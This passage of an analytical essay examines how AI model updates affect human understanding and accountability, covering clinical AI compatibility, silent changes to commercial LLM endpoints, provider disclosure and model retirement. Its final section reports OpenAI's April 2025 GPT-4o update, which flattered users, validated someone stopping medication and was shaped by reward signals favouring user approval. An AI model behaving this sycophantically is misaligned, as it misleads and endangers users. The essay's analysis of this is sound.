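Under conventional updating, doctors may be the first to discover a problem, and patients bear the risk until then. Continuous updating feeds new cases back into the model to keep improving it, and Hatherley notes that in healthcare this may make it harder to distinguish treating patients from doing research on them. Dynamic updating seems the best of the three for human understanding, because the provider learns of problems early and still releases distinct versions that someone can test, date and announce.

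None of the three guarantees improvement. Hatherley cites research showing that additional training data can lower a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already serves worst. The order in which an algorithm receives the data can also substantially change the result. Hatherley and Sparrow also warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learning from new cases overwrites what it learned earlier and its performance suddenly collapses.

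### What happens to users after an update

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran a well-known early experiment on this problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They start with a hypothetical doctor whose system predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. After a year, she has rightly learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. She may now make more mistakes about those patients than before, even though the system is more accurate overall.

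To test whether this happens, the researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to play a game. Each player judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin that labelled each one. The player could accept Marvin's label or use a "compute" option that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could discover, such as failing on objects that were both blue and square. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but could not learn to do the task themselves.

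After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. For one group of players, Marvin made errors in the same pattern but less often. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For instance, Marvin might now fail only on blue, square objects that were also small. A third group received an incompatible update, which was equally accurate but introduced errors on some objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly.

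Players who received the compatible update earned more than they would have without an update. Those who received the incompatible one earned less than if Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their earnings fell after the update and levelled off again once they had adapted.

The payments explain part of this result. At 80 per cent accuracy, a player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, since one mistake cancelled the earnings from four correct labels. A player who knew exactly when Marvin failed would average 3.2 cents per object before the update and at most 3.4 cents after it. The update could therefore add only a fifth of a cent per object, while each new error the player accepted cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose these amounts to imitate high-stakes decisions, where a mistake does far more harm than a correct answer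 does good. An incompatible update would probably do less harm where mistakes are less serious.

The game also made it easy to recover, because players saw the result of every decision immediately and could work out the new pattern within the remaining 75 objects. A doctor who sends a patient home may learn only weeks later that this was a mistake, or may never learn it. Hatherley worries about patient safety while doctors adjust, and that adjustment would, if anything, take longer than it did in the experiment.

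Players could see their earnings fall, whereas Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice a change when nothing points to it. They asked 252 online participants to identify people in American Civil War photographs using face recognition software. Each participant ran eight searches, each using either a Microsoft model from 2017 or its 2021 successor, chosen at random. On these photographs, the newer model returned 20 possible matches on average, compared with 378 for the older one, and ranked the correct matches much higher. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed.

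They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. They reported a change in 57 per cent of the cases where there was one and in 62 per cent of the cases where there was none, so their reports contained almost no information about whether the model had changed. They did rate the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. They found 63 per cent of the available matches in searches that used the newer model and 56 per cent with the older one, but they were no better at avoiding false matches with the newer model.

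These participants were new to the software, and a doctor with a year's experience might do better. But Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a Civil War photo website that a new model was available, then followed them for two weeks while they could switch between it and the old one. Most preferred the new model, but they gave incompatible explanations of the difference. Some thought the old model gave more weight to headgear, and one thought it was slower, although both took the same time. Telling users about a new version therefore does not ensure that they understand what changed.

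Notice of an update may also affect trust more than it improves judgement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier studies in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and in which simply being told of an update helped restore trust after failures. In a hospital, that restored trust may be misplaced.

### Updates that keep the old successes

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring how far an update preserves what users have learned. An update's compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose a provider tests both versions on the same 100 patients. The old version diagnoses 80 correctly and the new one 90, but the new one fails on 8 of the old version's 80. The update's compatibility is 72 out of 80, or 90%.

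| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Compatibility is 72 divided by 80, or 0.90. Suppose the doctor had learned exactly which 20 cases the old version got wrong and handled those correctly herself, so that together they made no mistakes. If nobody tells her about the update and she keeps her habits, she accepts the new version's answers in the other 80 cases, and 8 of those answers are wrong. She also keeps checking the 20 cases she distrusts, although the new version gets 18 of them right. The software makes half as many errors as before, but the number of patients who get a wrong diagnosis rises from none to 8.

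A score of 0.90 is not high in this example. The new version makes only 10 errors, so even if all of them fell among the 80 patients the old version got right, compatibility would be 70 divided by 80, or 0.875. If the errors were spread at random over the 100 patients, we would expect 8 of them among those 80, which gives exactly 0.90. Knowing where the old version succeeded therefore doesn't help the doctor predict where the new one will. Anyone who reports a compatibility score should also report the new version's accuracy.

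Ordinary training does little to protect compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in hospital. They did this with both a simple statistical model and a neural network. Compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, and was lowest for the simple model that predicted deaths. Most real updates add much less data, so they would probably introduce fewer new errors, but the usual training procedure doesn't reward a model for staying right where its predecessor was right.

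Their remedy adds a second penalty to training, which normally penalises every error according to its size. The second penalty applies to errors on examples that the old version got right, and the developer chooses its weight. If the weight is 1, such an error counts twice as much as an equally large error on any other example. Small weights improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but much larger weights made the new version noticeably less accurate.

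Hatherley sees this trade-off as the main limit of compatible updates, since a provider that updates to correct for dataset shift may have to give up part of the correction. He also points out that the score requires knowing the right answer for each test case. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no universally accepted definition or test, so nobody can be certain which of the old version's answers were correct. The score also counts every case equally. In the example above, compatibility would be 0.90 whether the 8 new errors were missed strokes or missed sprains.

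Bansal and colleagues distinguish compatibility with the old model as a whole from compatibility with one user's expectations, and the latter matters more for safety. If the doctor had never trusted the old version on those 8 cases, the new errors would do her patients no harm. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) applied this distinction by fitting each update to its user. This eased the conflict between accuracy and compatibility by about 4 per cent for some groups of users and 60 per cent for another. In a hospital, personalised updates would also recreate the problem of diverging copies, with two doctors on the same ward getting different answers about the same patient.

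### Explanations and reports

Another remedy is to explain the change to the doctor. The usual tools explain only the current version. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, which may help her judge today's diagnosis but doesn't show why last month's was different. Hatherley therefore proposes bi-factual explanations, which compare two actual diagnoses to explain why the current version gave this patient one when the previous version gave a similar patient another.

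Researchers have done little work so far on explanations of model updates, and Hatherley expects them to share the weaknesses of existing explanation tools, which approximate how a model reached its output and can produce a plausible but false account. He cites a study in which such tools generated reassuring explanations for the outputs of untrained models. A false explanation of why a new version is better could do more harm than no explanation, and a busy doctor would have one more thing to read.

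Reports avoid this danger because they describe what a model does and offer no explanation of how. After each update, the provider could issue an update card that lists new accuracy figures, changes in the training data and the kinds of patient for whom the model has become more or less reliable. Hatherley calls this dynamic model reporting. He doubts that anyone could keep it up for a system that changes every other day, or that general figures would help a doctor who wants to know why this patient's result is different. The first doubt is stronger. The doctor in his scenario would like a reason, but knowing that the new version is less reliable for patients like hers might be enough for a safe decision.

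Providers could also test each new version thoroughly and ask doctors to rely on the results. On this view, doctors can reasonably follow a more reliable version without knowing what changed. Hatherley replies that what matters is how well the doctor and system perform together, which can get worse even as the system itself improves. A system may also be more reliable than doctors overall but less reliable for a particular group of patients.

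Hatherley concludes that, until better methods exist, hospitals may often do best to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough for a doctor to read the old and new versions side by side. Critics say that simpler models are less accurate. Hatherley replies that researchers dispute this, and that a slightly less accurate model may still produce better results if doctors understand it. This is plausible for decisions based on a few measurements, but it is harder to see how it would work for scans, where the doctor has no short list of rules to read.

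### Reporting only the changes that matter

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers announce a change to a diagnostic system only if it exceeds a threshold. If a provider announces every change, doctors will stop reading the announcements, but if it announces none, doctors will rely on an outdated understanding of the system.

The provider first chooses measurements of whether the system is working properly, such as its accuracy, its stability for different groups of patients and its resistance to changes in the data. It then divides the possible results into levels. If an update moves the system to a different level, telling users is not enough, and the provider may have to withdraw the update or have the system assessed again, for example under the EU's AI Act. Ferrario and Hatherley focus mainly on updates that stay within a level, which the rules permit but which may still surprise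 users. For these, the provider calculates how far the measurements have moved from their values when the system first went into service, and must tell users if the distance exceeds a set threshold.

They illustrate this with a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer him to a specialist centre or keep him under observation. After eight months, new software in the hospitals' CT scanners changes the images slightly, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often than before. Under the proposal, the doctor's screen would show a notice that the model has changed and that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. She could tap it for a short comparison, while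 auditors would get a full technical record.

Whether the warning appears depends on what the provider measures. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the provider measures only overall accuracy, which has risen from 0.90 to 0.91. The distance is 0.01, so doctors get no warning. If the provider also tracks the share of patients over 75 for whom the system recommends transfer, and that share has risen from 0.30 to 0.40, the distance is 0.11 and the warning appears. A provider that doesn't measure elderly patients separately will therefore miss the change at almost any threshold.

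Because the rule compares each update with the original version, small changes that add up to a large one still trigger an announcement. But suppose an update changes the advice on elderly patients, the provider announces it and doctors adjust. If a later update restores the original behaviour, the distance from the original is zero again and the rule requires no announcement, although doctors still expect the changed advice. It would be safer to compare each update with both the original and the last version that doctors were told about.

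Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no general method determines the right measurements or threshold, and they leave these choices to be justified case by case and recorded in the system's documentation. In practice the provider would make most of them, since it runs the tests, and it has reasons to set the threshold too high or too low. A high threshold spares it from announcing changes that might worry customers, while a low one lets it say afterwards that it warned everybody. The hospital is better placed to identify the kinds of cases in which its doctors accept the system's output without checking, where a new error is most likely to reach a patient. It would make sense for the hospital to name these cases and for the provider to test the system on them. Judging by the participants in Mohanty and colleagues' study, neither can simply wait for doctors to complain.

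The proposal also aims to settle who is responsible for a harm. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a registrar, a doctor training as a specialist, treating a patient four days after the update. She keeps the patient under observation when the patient should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The registrar did not know the system had changed. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the registrar knew what she needed to know. With threshold-based disclosure, the provider announces the change, the hospital acknowledges it, and the doctor sees the warning. If the provider decided the change was too small to announce, it is responsible for that decision, which others can review.

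This gives the provider a clear responsibility that it lacked before, and it is the most useful part of the proposal. The other half is weaker. Ferrario and Hatherley hold that people who have received and acknowledged a warning are relying on the system appropriately. But in their example, the update made the system recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients, and the patient who came to harm was one whom the registrar did not transfer. If she had read about this change, she would have had even less reason to doubt the system's advice to keep him under observation. Everyone would be on record as informed, and she would be answerable for a mistake that the warning had not helped her avoid.

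## Commercial language models that change behind an unchanged name

Most businesses that build on a commercial language model never hold a copy of it. Their software sends each request to an endpoint, an address where a provider offers a model under a particular name. The provider decides which model runs under the name the business has chosen. The business is therefore in much the same position as Hatherley's doctor after an update, except that it may never see a pair of matching cases like the two patients who alerted her.

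### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm a popular suspicion that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was getting worse. The paper compared the March and June versions of the model on the same questions. In its first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent. In the revised edition, it fell from 84.0 per cent to 51.1 per cent.

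The figures differ because the researchers changed the questions. The first edition used 500 numbers, all prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, critics of the paper tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers (numbers with a divisor other than 1 and themselves). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, this change looked like a collapse in ability. For the revised edition, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. The June version called 98.7 per cent of all the numbers composite, which earns about half marks on a balanced test.

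But a model that called every number prime would also score 50 per cent, and the March version scored 84 per cent. The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. The critics used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not find the answer from clues such as the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and roughly 95 per cent of those have a factor below 30. If the March version still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must have got about 70 per cent of these easier composites right too. It could tell that 16,450 is even, but was probably guessing about numbers like 17,947, which is 131 times 137.

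The critics' main point is that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in the first stage of training, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. The results for GPT-4 fit this account. Chen and colleagues asked the model to think step by step, and in March it wrote out its reasoning in answers that averaged 638 characters. In June the answers averaged fewer than four characters, because the model gave only its final answer. Asking for reasoning raised accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 per cent in March but made practically no difference in June. The critics add that even the March answers mostly only looked like reasoning, since the model listed the possible divisors without dividing by them. Chen and colleagues checked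 eight of those answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound.

Whichever of them is right about the reasoning, a business whose prompt stopped working in June had a problem. The critics acknowledge that people work hard to find prompts that work for them, and that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt. Customers also could not have guessed which way the change would go. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model, improved on the same prime number test from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. James Zou told Fortune (2023) that outsiders did not know how the models or their training data had changed.

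OpenAI openly offered two dated versions, and the researchers could request either. The study therefore measured how much a replacement can alter a model's behaviour. It did not show that OpenAI had altered a version it had promised to keep the same. Customers whose software requested the March version by its date could keep using it while OpenAI offered it. Those who requested only "gpt-4" got whichever version OpenAI chose as current, and unless they tested the new one, they could not know that it no longer reasoned when asked to.

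### Detecting a change from a single token

A customer could rerun a large set of test questions every day, but this is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a public project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper presents a much cheaper method.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. Almost any change to a model's weights shifts these numbers slightly, even if the model keeps choosing the same words. The researchers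 therefore send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities.

These numbers vary even when nothing has changed, because a provider's computers process many customers' requests together and may send identical requests to different machines. The method therefore compares averages. Suppose that the three likeliest tokens average −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 on Monday, and −0.42, −1.49 and −3.03 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, and their mean of 0.02 is ordinary noise. If the averages on Wednesday are −1.70, −0.50 and −4.20, the mean difference from Monday is about 1.17. To test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the researchers pool the samples from both days and split them at random many times. If random splits almost never give such a large difference, they conclude that something has changed.

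They first tried this on five small open-weight models. They made 290 slightly altered copies of these models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. The method could detect that a model had been fine-tuned on a single example. At the prices for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, testing an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test that used 100 algebra questions.

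They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months, though not every endpoint for the whole period. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where about six would be expected at the average rate. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and keep it unchanged, but customers who rent it from a hosting company cannot see whether the company has altered its copy.

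When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

Without the providers' records, the researchers could not verify the 37 cases. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip or a new version of the software that runs the model, and it does not measure whether the answers got better or worse. One of the changes, at a provider called Chutes, was probably superficial, because the tokens were different but their probabilities were the same. The researchers may also have missed many real changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted only differences above 1.0 that were also at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, which made the field study far less sensitive than the laboratory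 tests. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that needs only the tokens themselves. It looks for inputs to which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. When the model is set to always pick the most likely token, a tiny change is enough to make an endpoint that used to alternate between two answers give only one. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, independently confirms one of these changes. It records that on 29 January the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Customers who had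 not read the changelog were still requesting the old model by name and getting answers from one they had not chosen.

Because these inputs are specific to one model, a customer may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by sending one fixed set of prompts to every endpoint.

Sometimes the provider does not know about a change either. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made some answers from its Claude models worse. Anthropic did not detect the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On the stricter reading of the tracing condition, those requests were outside human control until Anthropic found the faults. On the lenient reading, its engineers probably kept control throughout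 because they had the access and skill to investigate, though they had no sign of a problem until the answers had already got worse.

### What providers disclose

Customers, regulators and researchers rely heavily on the safety evaluations that providers publish. Suppose a provider tests a model on 100 requests for help with making weapons and reports that it refused 98. This is evidence about the model as tested, with the instructions and content filters in place at the time. It is also evidence about the model on sale today if nothing relevant has changed, or if somebody has checked that the changes make no difference. Otherwise the refusal rate may now be higher or lower, and a reader cannot tell which. A deployer who studied the report before choosing the model may therefore understand the version that was tested but not the one now answering its customers.

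Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can connect a published evaluation to the model in service. They count an undisclosed change as a silent update only if it materially affects what users see. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, release notes, retirement policy and safety reports. They relied on public documents and ordinary access to the services, and used archived web pages to see what the documents had said up to a year earlier. They also scored seven hosting companies on four further questions.

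The average provider scored 16.4 out of a possible 37 points. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8, although Meta's service was partly closed to the public during the study. The low scores were not for lack of safety testing:

| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
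| Documents how to request an exact version that will not change | 5 |
| Publishes which dated version each general name leads to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated | 1 |
| Ties its content policy to particular versions | 0 |

Only three or four of the nine explain changes in the behaviour of existing models. Abraham and Bucknall report four in one sentence but three in their scores.

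OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", which are names for changing product lines. Customers can request a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but OpenAI did not state which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the version it tested, reporting that it had evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in its final released form. But some of its scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest that any of several internal versions achieved, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but those scores do not describe the model that customers use.

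The same name can also refer to different versions of a model at different companies. The hosting companies Together AI and Groq both offer gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Together AI discloses that it stores the weights in a compressed format, which can affect the answers. Groq and the other five hosts do not disclose their formats. Since Together AI can publish this information, the others presumably could too.

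A provider's terms of service may limit outsiders' ability to test whether a model has changed. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. Cohere had one of the highest scores for disclosure, yet its terms forbid customers to use the service for benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time gave benchmarking as one of the concerns.

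All these figures describe what providers make public. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, and a provider with a poor score may know exactly which version it evaluated and which it is running. If so, someone there may well satisfy the tracing condition, but the deployer who accepted responsibility for the product cannot find out whether anyone does.

### When a provider should have to disclose a change

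European rules use phrases such as "substantial modification" to decide when a provider has to report or re-evaluate a changed model. Abraham and Bucknall argue that these phrases are too vague for the purpose, especially for changes to the software around a model. They propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves the model's scores on a set of tests past a threshold, significantly alters which requests it refuses, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have before. The provider must then evaluate the model again in full.
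- A drift trigger applies when the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from what they were. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes something around the model, such as its standing instructions, content filters, tools or the rules that decide which model handles a request. The provider must then log the change publicly within a set time.

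Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model would probably set off a drift trigger, and perhaps a capability trigger. A stricter content filter would set off at least a component trigger even though the weights are the same, whereas rules that apply only to the model would not cover it. Under Ferrario and Hatherley's proposal for diagnostic systems, users hear only about changes above a threshold. The component trigger has no threshold, so the log could become very long. Length is less of a problem for a log than for warnings on a doctor's screen, because deployers and auditors can search the log when something goes wrong. But a small business would still need some kind of alert to notice the one entry that affects its product.

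Abraham and Bucknall recognise that a provider could learn to keep its results steady on the test prompts while its model changed in other ways. They suggest replacing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set. They also propose a legal safe harbour for outsiders who test models in good faith for research or auditing, so that providers could not use their terms of service to stop them. The safe harbour seems essential, because without it only the provider would be measuring whether its own changes had crossed the threshold. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and they have not worked out how the scheme would apply to open-weight models.

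### What a pinned version keeps the same

Until such rules exist, customers can protect themselves to some extent by requesting a pinned version. Without one, the model can change often. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months. A deployer who has tested a pinned version can expect its weights to stay the same. When the provider releases a new version, the deployer can compare the two and decide when to switch, so the understanding it gained from its tests lasts longer.

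In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told customers that model versions with the same date were identical on all platforms and did not change. It has since clarified that this promise covers only the weights. The software that distributes requests, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the method of choosing tokens can all change, and Anthropic warns that this occasionally causes minor differences in a model's behaviour. It tells customers that if a previously stable version behaves unexpectedly, such a change is the most likely cause.

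A pinned version doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and a customer's own tests may be the only way to find out that something has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues for treating a hosted model like any other outside software that a product depends on, and testing each new release before adopting it. But a provider can change the service without issuing a release, so customers don't know when to test. The cheap monitoring that Chauvin and his co-authors developed would help, because a company could check the log probabilities every hour and rerun its own, more expensive tests only when they shift. This works only with providers that return log probabilities, and those providers can stop accepting the requests it relies on. In September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

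People who use a chatbot through its website usually can't choose to stay on a fixed version. They receive whatever the provider releases, including updates that turn out badly, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Retirement

Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and possibly as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal reasons require it to act faster. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models and gives the earliest date on which each current model could be retired. For recent models, this date is a year after release.

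Notice periods are often no longer than the minimum. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three for dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. This was criticised in a thread on the OpenAI community forum as coming "without required notice", and OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period. Users of the ChatGPT website had even less notice. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had already removed the model once, when it released GPT-5, and had brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time.

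A retirement is at least announced. The deployer knows the date, has both models available for a while, and can run its own cases on each, as OpenAI advises. If it does nothing and the replacement harms a customer, its responsibility traces back to that neglect. Sixty days' notice may be plenty for a tool that summarises meetings, but a hospital that has to test a replacement on its own patients' records could easily need longer. A deployer that fine-tuned a model also loses that work, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they come from.

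Retiring a model also removes evidence. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. Of these, 41.6 per cent concern a model with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 256 cases the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is an audit by researchers of their own earlier study. Ten of the fifteen models named in that study were gone by 17 August 2026, about two months after the researchers finished measuring.

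If a provider has retired a model version, an investigator who wants to know why it gave harmful advice last year cannot ask it the same question again and has to rely on whatever logs the deployer kept. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point. That would let someone rerun the model, but they could reproduce what the customer saw only if the provider had also kept the filters, instructions and other software used with the model at the time.

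## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Outsiders who notice a change in a commercial model can seldom find out what its provider knew beforehand. One update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is an exception, because OpenAI published an account of its own review and journalists later interviewed its staff. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they like to hear even when it is false or bad for them.

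### From Thursday to Monday

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users.

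By then users had posted many examples on social media. One had apparently saved a toaster at the expense of some cows and cats in a version of the trolley problem, and ChatGPT said this was not "wrong" but "revealing" (CNN, 2025). Another asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. When a third wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Gerken's BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

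Users picked these examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI described the problem as wider than flattery, saying the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### How several good changes made a bad one

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into a single model. They first fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

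The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

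An example with invented numbers shows how this could escape notice. Suppose that a candid answer scored 10 points higher than a flattering one under the old signals. One change cuts this lead by 6 points and another by 7. An engineer who tests either change alone finds the candid answer still ahead, by 4 points or by 3. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 3 points, and training steers the model towards it.

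OpenAI called its explanation of the update's sycophancy an early assessment and has not published how much each change contributed. The company had seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some conversations but had no evidence that it did so generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams mainly blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

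### What the review found before launch

The update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
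| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its manner | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | A small share of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of other users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their tests were not yet part of the launch process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

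The A/B test was especially unlikely to expose the fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the product. The training had just given users' approval more influence, and a model that has learned to please users will do well on those measures.

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that this version, known internally as HH, was too eager to keep conversations going and used over-the-top language to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody recorded the discussion in the formal results. If the employees are right, though, the warning was clearer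 than OpenAI's report suggests.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' concerns, which it called "subjective flags", were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, and a week later it called this the wrong decision. By 26 April its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already admitted publicly that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people.

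### What the staff could have understood

In its report, OpenAI writes that "we" made the decision and names nobody. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as the person overseeing the update. OpenAI also accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. The answerability part of the tracing condition therefore poses little difficulty.

The tracing condition also requires someone to understand the system. The engineers knew which reward signals they had combined, the testers knew that the model's manner had changed, and the product managers knew that users liked it. No one appears to have put these facts together and concluded that the model would congratulate a person for stopping their medication. If tracing requires actual understanding, HH did not meet the condition when OpenAI released it to hundreds of millions of people. If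 it requires only the ability to understand, HH probably did, because the staff had the model, the skill to test it, the power to postpone the launch and a reason to look further.

Before the testers gave their warning, OpenAI's staff could have examined the model for many possible faults, and it would be harsh to blame them for missing one. Afterwards they knew roughly where to look, and a few dozen conversations in which testers proposed foolish or dangerous plans might have been enough to show whether the fault was there. Being "in the position to understand" should therefore depend on what a person has been alerted to, as well as on access and expertise. An organisation can lose that position if the people who receive the warning cannot stop a launch and the people who can stop it treat the warning as a matter of taste.

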